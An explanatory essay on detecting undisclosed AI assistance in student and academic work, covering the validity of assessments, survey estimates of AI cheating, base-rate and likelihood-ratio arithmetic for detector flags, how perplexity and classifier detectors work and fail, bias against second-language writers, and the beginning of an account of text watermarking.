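# Detecting undisclosed AI assistance in assessments, and what it teaches about measuring the abilities of people and AI systems

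## What an assessment claims and how its errors are counted

Schools, universities, licensing bodies and employers use assessments to find out what people can do. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, candidates have had cheap software that can write a passable essay or solve a problem set, and examiners often cannot tell who did the work. Undisclosed AI assistance is help from an AI system that a candidate does not declare, when the rules of the assessment forbid such help or require candidates to declare it. Examiners look for evidence of it in the finished text, in statistical marks that AI companies can build into their products' output, in unusual patterns of scores, in logs of how the candidate wrote, and in the candidate's supervised work and answers to questions. Researchers who test AI systems have a related problem, because a system can score above its real ability if it came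 across the answers during the test, or below it if the researchers failed to elicit that ability.

### From a score to an ability

An examiner scores answers and uses the score to draw a conclusion about an ability that nobody can observe directly, which testing specialists call the construct. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support that conclusion for a particular use, so a test in itself is neither valid nor invalid. The same mathematics score may be good evidence that a pupil has learned this year's syllabus but poor evidence that she would make a good engineer. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane recommended writing out the whole inference as an argument, with its steps and assumptions, and then judging how plausible each one is.

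Treating the mark on a take-home history essay as evidence of a student's ability rests on roughly four assumptions: the question calls for reasoning from sources, the marker can recognise good reasoning, a student who reasons well here would do so on similar questions, and the student produced the essay under the conditions the course set. Undisclosed AI assistance makes the last assumption false. The mark may still be an accurate judgement of the essay, but it is no longer evidence about the student, at least for whatever part of the work she left to the AI.

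It matters a great deal how much of the work the AI did. Ruth and Carl are hypothetical students on the same course. Ruth works out her own argument about the revolutions of 1848, drafts the essay, and asks a chatbot to smooth the English. Carl gives the chatbot the question and hands in what comes back. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) open *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* with a similar pair and ask whether the two deserve the same outcome. Carl's mark isn't good evidence of his ability in either history or English composition. Ruth's mark is still decent evidence if the assessment is meant to measure historical reasoning, but it is less reliable if the course is in English composition, because fluent prose is part of what that course certifies.

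*Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) argues that universities should treat cheating as one threat to validity among several. An assessment that excludes disabled students also misjudges what people can do, so a technology that reduces cheating can still make validity worse if it creates such problems. Help that breaks no rule can also reduce validity, and *When Students Use AI*, a preprint on assessment design, considers it alongside illegitimate use. If the course had allowed everything Carl did, he would have done nothing dishonest, but his mark would be uninformative. This seems right as an account of measurement, but it leaves out much of what a disciplinary panel has to do, because a panel must decide whether a particular person broke a particular rule.

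### What the rules forbid

Nobody can tell from Ruth's essay alone whether she broke a rule. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) argues that whether AI use is appropriate depends on the work, how someone produced it, and the policy in force. Its examples come from academic conferences. In 2026, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, let authors use AI for grammar and editing without mentioning it, while ICLR, another machine-learning conference, required them to declare any use of a language model. If Ruth didn't declare her polishing, it would be allowed at NeurIPS but count as undisclosed assistance at ICLR.

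A detector, meaning software that scores a finished text for signs that AI wrote it, can rate a reviewer who followed the rules as more suspicious than one who broke them. Suppose one peer reviewer writes her own assessment of a manuscript and has a model correct the English, which most conference policies allow. Another pastes the confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, which breaks those policies even though he then writes every word of the review himself. The detector would rate her review as more suspicious than his.

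Whether a student wrote an essay is also a separate question from whether she understands it. Carl might have studied the chatbot's essay closely enough to defend every claim in it, and a third student might have written each sentence herself by rewording a textbook she did not understand. Proof of authorship can settle a disciplinary case, but it is only indirect evidence of what a student knows.

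An institution must also choose which ability to certify. Unaided performance is what a person achieves without the help or tools that the assessment excludes. A hospital may want to know what a junior doctor can do when the software is down, while a marketing firm may care only how good an employee's work is with a chatbot open. Both abilities are reasonable to measure, and some universities now set AI-free assessments alongside others that build AI use in. But an examiner cannot treat a score from one condition as evidence about the other. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* reports that in one class at Brown University, about half of the students' apparent knowledge disappeared when they worked without AI.

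### Use and misuse in the surveys

In a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, 94% said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*). The most common uses were explaining concepts (61%) and summarising articles (49%). A quarter of students had included AI text after editing it, and 12% had put AI text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

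Only that last group looks much like Carl, and the 12% figure is not a misconduct rate, because the pollsters asked what students had ever done without asking what their courses allowed. Among respondents, 36% said their institution encouraged them to use AI. About 15% considered it acceptable to include AI text directly, slightly more than the share who had done so.

American students describe their own AI use similarly, but they think much worse of their peers. Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 US college students in September. In that sample 61% said they used AI to explain difficult concepts and 8% said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing, but 50% thought that their peers pasted text this way. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, reported that 23% said they used AI to draft essays and 54% thought that their peers did. Sacerdote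 and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, the working paper behind the survey, call the gaps striking. They allow that students may hide their own cheating, overestimate everyone else's, or describe the worst case they have seen. Against the last explanation, they point out that own and peer figures match well for harmless uses (61% and 58% for explaining concepts). This match is evidence against a general tendency to overestimate what peers do, but students could still overestimate misbehaviour in particular, since that is what people gossip about. The peer figure also can't be used as a rate of pasting, because half of all students could know somebody who pastes even if only one student in each seminar does it.

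Because students are reluctant to admit cheating, Newton (2025) used a list experiment in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* He gave one group of students six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading", and asked only how many were true of them. A second group got the same six plus a statement that they had used AI to cheat in the past 12 months. Students don't reveal their answer to any single statement, but the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who cheated. The estimate was 21.9%, while 8.9% admitted cheating when he asked them directly. This privacy makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error was about 6.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from roughly 9% to 35%.

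A further 9.4% of the students Newton asked directly said they had used AI and did not know whether it was cheating. The free-text answers suggest why. One dyslexic student had AI turn their own notes into a first draft, then rewrote it, and called this cheating. Another student had ChatGPT plan an essay and said this was not cheating. Yet 85% of the whole sample said they knew their university's rules.

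The largest survey has the same weakness. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and his colleagues questioned more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities in spring 2024 and published the results in Science in May 2026. About two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov told Kapoor in an interview for the university that the numbers are conservative, because students had to recognise that their use was not allowed to report it as cheating. Two biologists also object, in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026), that the question covered only submitting AI-generated content as one's own, so it missed AI answers to multiple-choice questions, and that the data predate much more capable models.

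Counting software flags doesn't rely on students to confess. *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells detection tools to universities, found at least some evidence of AI writing in half of the student work it assessed. But that total counts Ruths and Carls together, includes the detector's false alarms, and leaves out whatever the detector missed.

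So the share of submissions that break a rule is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and much of that uncertainty comes from how cheating is defined. Dawson and colleagues note that claims that more than 90% of students cheat have come from long checklists of prohibited acts, where ticking even one trivial item counts as cheating. Anyone estimating the rate for a particular exam has to specify the act, the task and the rule.

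### Counting errors in 1,000 essays

That figure largely determines how far anyone should trust an accusation. Four quantities are involved. The false positive rate is the share of honest work that a method wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of AI-assisted work that it misses, and the catch rate is one minus the false negative rate. The base rate is the share of all submissions that involve undisclosed AI assistance. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged submissions that do involve it, which is what a panel judging a flagged essay needs to know.

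If 20% of 1,000 essays are AI-assisted, 200 are assisted and 800 are honest. A method with an 80% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 160 of the 200 and 8 of the 800, so 160 of its 168 flags are correct. In another course, where only 2% of 1,000 essays involve undisclosed help, the same method, with the same error rates, catches 16 of 20 and wrongly flags about 10 of the 980 honest ones. More than a third of the students it flags there are innocent.

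| Per 1,000 essays, 1% false positive rate | 20% base rate, 80% caught | 2% base rate, 80% caught | 20% base rate, 4% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted essays | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| True flags | 160 | 16 | 8 |
| False flags | 8 | about 10 | 8 |
| AI-assisted essays missed | 40 | 4 | 192 |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 62% | 50% |

In the last column, the catch rate falls to 4%, and there are as many false flags as true ones, even though a fifth of the class cheated and the false positive rate is still 1%. Such a fall is realistic. Karr and colleagues found that two commercial detectors flagged fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts after the abstracts had been run through a humanizer, a program that rewrites AI text to pass as human. At a 4% catch rate, an examiner also learns almost nothing from the absence of a flag, since 192 of the 984 unflagged essays are AI-assisted, nearly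 the same proportion as in the whole class.

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) considers a less accurate detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Its positive predictive value is about 16% when 1% of essays are AI-generated and 95% when half of them are. Universities have based decisions on simpler calculations. According to Do, in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Vanderbilt University multiplied Turnitin's stated false positive rate of about 1% by the 75,000 papers it had checked in a year, and estimated that 750 students' papers had been wrongly flagged. This calculation assumes that all 75,000 papers were honestly written, so 750 is an upper estimate for that error rate. It also doesn't show what share of the flags were wrong, which could be anywhere from very few to nearly all.

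Suppose Ruth's course permits polishing, and that of the 1,000 essays, 200 are like Carl's, 300 are polished like hers, and 500 involved no AI. Suppose too that the detector flags half of the polished essays, which is within the 38% to 80% range that Karr and colleagues measured on abstracts reworded by a model. It then flags 160 essays by students who broke the rules, 150 by students who did what the course allowed, and 5 by students who used no AI. The positive predictive value drops from 95% to 51%. Nearly all the flagged essays did involve AI, but about half of the accusations of rule-breaking are false. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia therefore want a false positive rate to mean the share of *permitted* work that a method flags, and want institutions to set the tolerable rate before they see any cases.

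### Weighing evidence

The same arithmetic has a more compact form, which helps when there is more than one clue. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the essay is AI-assisted, divided by the probability of seeing it if the essay is honest. For the method with an 80% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80. Bayes' rule then gives

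odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 80 raises those odds to 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. If the base rate is 2%, the same flag raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 80 to 49, a probability of 62%. With the 4% catch rate, the likelihood ratio is 4, so a flag raises odds of 1 to 4 to even, a probability of 50%.

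A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and people often forget to say which two. A flag is 80 times as probable for Carl's essay as for one that involved no AI, but only 1.6 times as probable as for a polished essay like Ruth's (80% against 50%, on the assumption above). A flag can therefore be strong evidence that AI was involved but very weak evidence about whether the student used it as Carl did or as Ruth did.

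When pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply. Suppose the log of a writing session contains one very large paste, and such pastes occur in 30% of AI-assisted essays and 3% of honest ones (the figures are invented). The paste then has a ratio of 10. At a 2% base rate, the flag and the paste together raise the odds of AI assistance from 1:49 to 800:49, a probability of 94%. The two are independent if, among honest essays, those with a flag are no more likely than the rest to contain a large paste, and the same is true among AI-assisted essays. This condition can fail. If Ruth polished her draft in a chatbot, which was permitted, and pasted it back, that one act produced both the flag and the paste.

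A second detector adds less evidence than an independent test would, because detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all written by humans. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% on average. If their errors had been independent, all seven should have flagged the same essay in about 3 cases at most. They did so in 18, and the wording of those 18 essays was markedly more predictable than that of the others. Seven flags on one of these essays were much closer to a single finding that its wording was predictable than to seven independent findings that AI wrote it.

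Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first, and flags 90% of the AI-assisted essays and half of the honest essays that the first one flagged. Its flag then multiplies the odds of AI assistance by only 1.8. At a 2% base rate, an essay flagged by both has about a 75% chance of being AI-assisted. Treating the flags as independent, and so multiplying 80 by 80, would give 99%. To measure this overlap, evaluators need to count how often both detectors flag the same honest texts. Karr and colleagues found moderate agreement between two detectors on a mixture of original and AI-rewritten abstracts, but overall agreement also counts the cases where both detectors are right.

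### When nobody knows the truth

All of these calculations take the error rates as given. Researchers can measure these rates easily in a laboratory because they produce the texts themselves and know which ones a model wrote, but nobody has that information in a real class. Schnell argues that an error rate applies to a detector used with a particular population of writers, models and tasks, and may change if any of them changes.

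Running a detector on work from before ChatGPT existed partly solves the problem of counting false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with old applications and found very low false positive rates for two detectors, as long as only outright "AI" verdicts counted. But those rates may not hold for newer writing. Karr and colleagues' two detectors flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and 15% and 9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the newer authors surely used AI, but others may write differently now because they have read so much machine prose, so no one can say how many of those flags were mistakes.

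False negatives have no such remedy. The admissions researchers say they cannot meaningfully estimate false negatives without knowing which applicants used AI, so they rely instead on laboratory results for fully AI-written text. Proven misconduct cases would be a poor substitute because they over-represent students careless enough to get caught.

Nobody can work out the base rate from the number of flags without knowing the error rates. The share of work that a method flags equals the base rate times the catch rate, plus the honest share times the false positive rate. The 168 flags in the first example fit a class where 20% had undisclosed help, but they fit equally well a class where about 40% did and the method catches only 40% of them. They also fit a class where about 16% did and the false positive rate is 5%, in which case 42 of the accused are innocent instead of 8. Surveys do not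 settle which base rate is right. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which tests a way of protecting exercises against students who copy AI answers blindly, uses prior probabilities of 1% and 5% for that behaviour. It notes that these are not conversions of survey figures on AI use or misconduct, which cover far more than blind copying.

A false-positive rate that is correct on average can still mislead about one student. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that an assessor generally does not know how a given student writes, so the detector has to work across every style in the student body. The paper adds that any text-only detector strong enough to be useful will falsely flag students at a rate that depends on how much those styles overlap with AI prose. The size of that rate has to be measured. But if Ruth writes careful, plain English as her second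 language, her risk of a false flag may be many times the 1% that a university quotes for everyone, and an assessor with a single essay from her cannot tell whether it is.

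## Judging from the finished text whether AI wrote it

An assessor with only the finished essay can look for signs of AI in its wording, using either statistical detection software or an experienced marker's judgement. The best commercial detectors are now very good at recognising unaltered chatbot text. They are much less dependable once a person or another program has reworked the text, and they can't reliably distinguish Ruth's polishing from Carl's copying.

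### How detectors work

Many detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, based on the words so far. After "In 1848 revolutions spread across", it might give "Europe" a probability of 0.8 and "kitchens" practically none. Chatbots pick mostly from the likelier words, so another language model usually finds their prose easy to predict. To measure this, the detector runs the essay through a language model, notes the probability p that the model gave to each of the N words the writer actually used, and calculates the perplexity:

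perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N).

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, the same as if each word were picked from 20 equally likely options. Low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and on burstiness, which is how much predictability varies across the text.

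Predictable wording can have other causes. The methods section of a lab report is predictable whoever writes it, while a chatbot's answer to a bizarre question may be full of improbable words. Some detectors therefore compare two models. Binoculars, one of several detectors tested in *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), divides the essay's perplexity by a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions for the same passage are under the other model. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. A low ratio means that the wording is unusually predictable even for that subject. DetectGPT instead makes many small changes to the passage. Most changes make a model's text less probable, because such text tends to be near a local peak of probability, whereas changes to a human sentence have more mixed effects.

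Other developers have a neural network learn the differences from texts of known origin, training it to give AI text a high score and human text a low one. To avoid false positives, Emi and Spero (2024), of the company Pangram Labs, searched large collections of human writing for documents that an early version of their classifier wrongly flagged, had a language model write a matching text for each, and trained the classifier again on both. The matching is important because a network will use any difference between the human and AI texts. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review of the field, warns that because ChatGPT's answers tend to be longer than human answers to the same prompt, careless training produces a detector that mistakes long human texts for AI.

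Every method gives an essay a score, and the detector flags the essay if its score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer honest students but misses more AI text. Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. But a university has to pick one threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that it first choose the highest false positive rate it will accept, say 0.5%, then set each detector's threshold to stay within that limit and compare how much AI text each one misses.

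### Results on unaltered AI text

Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, ran one of the independent tests most favourable to detectors. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020 (news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés) and had four language models write a counterpart to each. They tested three commercial detectors at a threshold of 0.5. Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed at most 2.9%. Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.1% but missed 37% of the passages by one model. An open-source detector built for the 2019 model GPT-2 flagged 95% of the human passages, so the choice of detector matters a lot. But none of the passages were student essays, and half of the human ones came from novels published before 2000, which are probably easier than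 undergraduate essays to tell from a chatbot's prose.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in June 2026 with newer models. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, by 99 published authors, all written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. No detector missed more than two of the 297 passages that models wrote from a short, ordinary prompt. When the models had five samples of an author's work to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

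Turnitin's detector has also done well on unmixed text. Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University gave it 81 sample essays, some human, some AI and some a mixture, and it flagged none of the human ones, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). The percentages it gave for mixed essays were unreliable. They were often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently too low when it had written 70% or more. The University of Wisconsin-Superior's *Canvas* guide for staff explains that Turnitin scores overlapping segments and averages them, so a result of 50% doesn't mean that AI wrote half of the words. The percentage is much too unreliable for a panel to treat 30% as minor help and 70% as serious misconduct.

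A detector that wrongly flags none of n independent human texts could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, that limit is 0.6%, or somewhat higher in practice because each author contributed five passages, so they aren't fully independent. Even if all 81 of Atamhenwan's essays had been written by humans, the limit would have been 3.7%, more than three times the 1% that Turnitin says its false positive rate stays under.

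### Edited and disguised text

Karr and colleagues tested cases between Ruth's and Carl's. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced three versions of each: the abstract reworded, the abstract reworded with access to the full article, and a new abstract written from the article alone. Pangram and GPTZero scored every text at a threshold of 0.5, before and after a commercial humanizer rewrote it.

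| Share flagged, 2013–15 / 2023–25 | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% / 14.9% | 0% / 8.9% |
| AI rewording of the abstract | 64.4% / 80.1% | 37.6% / 48.5% |
| AI rewording, with the article to hand | 80.1% / 82.1% | 45.4% / 51.2% |
| New AI abstract from the article | 97.4% / 97.3% | 84.3% / 85.1% |
| All three AI versions, after the humanizer | 1.5% / 3.4% | 4.0% / 3.9% |

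The detectors clearly respond to the amount of rewriting, but no threshold usefully separates help with English from text written entirely by AI. On the recent abstracts, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only lowers the share of reworded abstracts it flags from 85% to 80%. The comparison with Ruth is also imperfect, because the prompt went further than correcting grammar and asked for improved prose that sounded more human, with at least some changes. A student who accepts a few suggested commas is presumably less likely to be flagged than these figures imply.

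It is unclear how many of the flags on recent originals were mistakes, but flags were far more common in some fields than in others. Pangram flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of recent theology abstracts, while GPTZero flagged 1% and 15%. Karr and colleagues point out that scores rise with long words and academic vocabulary (correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 across originals and rewrites), and suspect that the detectors are reacting to style. That can't be the whole explanation. Theologians presumably used long words in 2013 too, yet neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from that period, so something about the way people write these abstracts has changed since then.

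Detectors do worse on student work than on abstracts or novels. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) evaluated 13 detectors on more than 280,000 samples of coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on code and short coursework. The paper also found a bias in science and engineering, which it attributes to how formulaic technical writing is. The abstracts showed the reverse pattern, so a university can't predict which of its departments will get the false flags without running the detector on old work from each one.

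Methods based on predictability lose the most accuracy when a model rewrites the text. Wang and colleagues had language models rewrite passages of US government prose in a stereotypically AI-like style. On the rewrites by 2026 models, Binoculars and a faster relative of DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the human originals usually scored as more machine-like than the AI versions. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the same two methods caught over 90% of text a model had written from scratch, at a 1% false positive rate, but only 15% to 31% of human text a model had reworded.

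Results on humanizers conflict. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer passages after a humanizer had rewritten them, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. In the later experiment with abstracts, both detectors missed at least 96%. The two teams used different humanizers, and the choice of humanizer seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. The detectors' average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.13 for one humanizer to 0.96 for another. The humanizer at 0.13 came from the same company as the one that had got the abstracts past Pangram and GPTZero. The detectors may have caught up by then, or the settings and the kind of text may have made the difference. Either way, a detector's catch rate for humanized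 text is a poor guide to how well it will work next term.

Humanizers also damage the text. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. A marker who checks quotations against their sources might notice a changed quotation, but honest students misquote too. Some people also defeat detectors without a humanizer. In *Trusting AI to detect AI?*, a mixture of edits got up to 88% of AI text past detectors.

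### Second-language writers

Concern about second-language writers goes back to Weixin Liang's 2023 experiment, in which seven detectors had an average false positive rate of 61% on essays from TOEFL, an English test for people who speak another first language. Of these essays, 97% were flagged by at least one detector, while the same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, as HumTech's *The Imperfection of AI Detection Tools* recounts. The two groups also differed in age and topic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. But when Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%. The usual explanation, which Do gives, is that people writing carefully in a second language use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, and many detectors treat a narrow range as a sign of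 AI.

Those detectors are now more than three years old, and later tests have been more reassuring. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), at the testing company ETS, built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Emi and Spero report the same for Pangram, though they were testing their own product. Do mentions a study in which all 160 genuine student assignments received an AI score of zero, but does not say how many of the students were writing in a second language.

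So the 61% figure shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of current detectors. The problem may remain, though, because none of the later results comes from an independent test of today's leading products on coursework by second-language students. Better detectors also won't protect students whose course allows them to have a chatbot polish their English, since a detector that correctly identifies the polishing will still flag them. Second-language students have more reason than most to ask for this help.

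### Human readers

Markers who aren't looking for AI rarely notice it. In an experiment at the University of Reading, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted unedited GPT-4 answers to take-home exams in five undergraduate psychology modules, under the names of 33 invented students. The markers did not know about the experiment and raised no concern about 94% of the submissions. The AI answers scored about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. Markers may have become more suspicious since then, but the models have also improved.

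Markers identify AI text better when they are asked to look for it. Revell, Yeadon and colleagues mixed ChatGPT's essays on Old English poetry with essays by Oxford first-years, and markers identified the origin correctly about 79% of the time. The best of three detectors was correct 96% of the time. But markers may not report AI text even when they have a detector's results. In *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education*, Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2023) placed 22 AI-written submissions among genuine student work, using prompts designed to make detection harder. Turnitin found some AI text in 91% of the AI-written submissions, but the academics who saw its results reported only 55% for possible misconduct.

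Practice seems to make a large difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people who often use chatbots for their own writing to judge 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or run through a humanizer. This is better than most detectors manage, and readers can explain their judgements, unlike a detector that gives only a score. But universities can hardly assign five practised readers to every essay, and Jabarian and Imas doubt that the approach could cope with the volume of writing that needs screening. Most teachers don't think they have the skill. *In the AI arms race, teachers can use detection tools* (Nelson, 2026) reports a Coursera survey in which 26% felt able to spot AI work, down from 42% in 2023. Nelson is a director at Turnitin, and the survey measured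 confidence, which may have little to do with accuracy.

A marker who knows that a detector has flagged an essay may look for confirmation and find it in tidy grammar or formulaic phrasing. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* warns that this isn't independent verification, and that comparing an essay with the student's earlier work can penalise students who have improved. If a panel wants to count a marker's opinion as separate evidence, it should get that opinion before the marker hears the detector's score.

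### A limit on all detectors

Some of these failures might only show that the detectors need improvement. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how well the best possible detector could do, and proved that

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

TV is the total variation distance between human and AI writing, each treated as a probability distribution over all possible texts. For any set of texts, a human text has some probability of falling in the set, and so does an AI text. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so no detector's catch rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. The formula follows from adding up this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1.

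If TV is 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, hardly better than chance. At a false positive rate of 1%, such a detector could catch at most 11% of AI texts. Catching 80% at the same rate would require a TV of at least 0.79.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to shrink as models improved. For text from an ordinary prompt, it hasn't yet shrunk enough to matter for detection. Epoch AI's results are possible only if TV is close to 1 for that mixture of published authors and mid-2026 models. TV probably remains high because a chatbot can write well without writing like the whole range of human authors, and because AI companies train their chatbots towards a recognisable style.

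But a detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, because a better detector might succeed on the same texts. Wang and colleagues found that on humanized government prose, four detectors had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69, while Jev, a general-purpose model they simply asked who had produced the text, reached 0.864. By the formula, an AUROC that high requires a TV of at least 0.48. Jev still isn't ready for use on students, because at a threshold of 0.5 it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI.

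Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic because it assumes a single sample. If a detector has n independent texts from the same source, the total variation distance between human and AI collections of n texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Detection is therefore always possible with enough text, unless the two distributions are identical. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving TV quadruples the number needed. Longer texts help for a similar reason, which fits the poor results on short coursework.

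This is a good reply for somebody investigating a social media account with thousands of posts, but it helps a teacher much less. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, also reports that more samples make detection much easier. However, a teacher who has set one essay has no more samples to collect. Even a teacher with four essays from the same student can't assume they all came from the same source, since the student may have written three and used AI for the fourth when short of time.

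The bound also depends on whose writing counts as human, so the problem Garland sees in a diverse student body remains no matter how good or bad the AI is. Suppose 5% of students write in a style close to a chatbot's, and a detector wrongly flags 20% of their honest essays and nobody else's. Its false positive rate for the whole university is then 1%, which is the figure the vendor might advertise. Improving the detector may reduce the 20%, but as long as the styles overlap, reducing it beyond a certain point means missing more AI text. Garland recommends redesigning assessments so that a decision doesn't have to depend on a single document.

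### What universities do with detectors

Many universities have reached the same conclusion on less mathematical grounds. Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes American universities turning away from detection even as chatbots make cheating easier. Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, Yale has also disabled it, and the University of Wisconsin-Madison decided not to offer a detector, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Nine South African universities described their policies to Mashabane for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026). Some had dropped detectors, one had never adopted them, and many said that a detector's result could not be conclusive evidence of misconduct.

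Washington State University gave specific reasons for cancelling its contract in February 2026. Token Runner reports that the detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and that the university estimated almost 1,500 of them were falsely flagged. Like Vanderbilt's estimate, this applies a 1% error rate as if every assignment were honest. The university's hearing records are better evidence. In one in three of the AI cases they heard from 2023 to 2025, the boards found the student "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. These students weren't necessarily all innocent, but the university had put them through a hearing based on the detector's result alone.

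With a plagiarism checker, a panel can see the earlier document that a passage matches, and the student can respond to the comparison. An AI detector provides only its own statistical estimate, as the University of Kentucky notes. The university has no licence for a detector and advises its teachers against using one for assessment. It also warns of privacy risks when teachers upload student work to outside companies without an agreement.

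Other universities have kept detectors but limited how staff can use the scores. The University of Melbourne still provides Turnitin's AI score for English texts of 300 to 15,000 words, but it tells staff in its *Turnitin* guide that the score does not indicate whether a student has committed misconduct. Brown University recommends using scores to start a conversation about how the student approached the work. Turnitin now describes its product in much the same way. The company told Times Higher Education that it withholds scores below 20% and accepts missing some AI writing to avoid unfounded accusations.

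This seems a sensible use of a detector that rarely flags untouched human writing, particularly if the teacher also looks at drafts. But the detector's flags still determine which students the teacher talks to. Carl may avoid the conversation by using a humanizer, while Ruth has to explain herself even though she only had her English corrected.

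## Watermarks placed in AI output

Detection software has to rely on style, which honest writers may share with a chatbot. An AI company can make detection easier by building a watermark into its model's output. The watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but the company can test for. Honest writing matches the pattern only by chance, so a careful writer of plain English should run little more risk of a false flag than anyone else. But the test works only on text from a company that adds a watermark, and only if enough of the original wording survives.

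### Steering the choice of words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses a random number to choose the next token. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", which could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". A long answer contains many such choices, and a watermark uses a secret key to influence them.

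*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that uses a "green list" of tokens. Before choosing each token, the software seeds a random number generator with the previous token and the key, then uses it to put a fraction γ of the vocabulary on the green list and the rest on a red list. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and picks the next token in the usual way. If the next word is equally likely to be "overcast" or "grey" and only "grey" is green, setting δ = 2 raises the odds in favour of "grey" from 1 to about 7.4, a probability of 88%. The list changes with the previous token, so the text as a whole doesn't overuse "grey".

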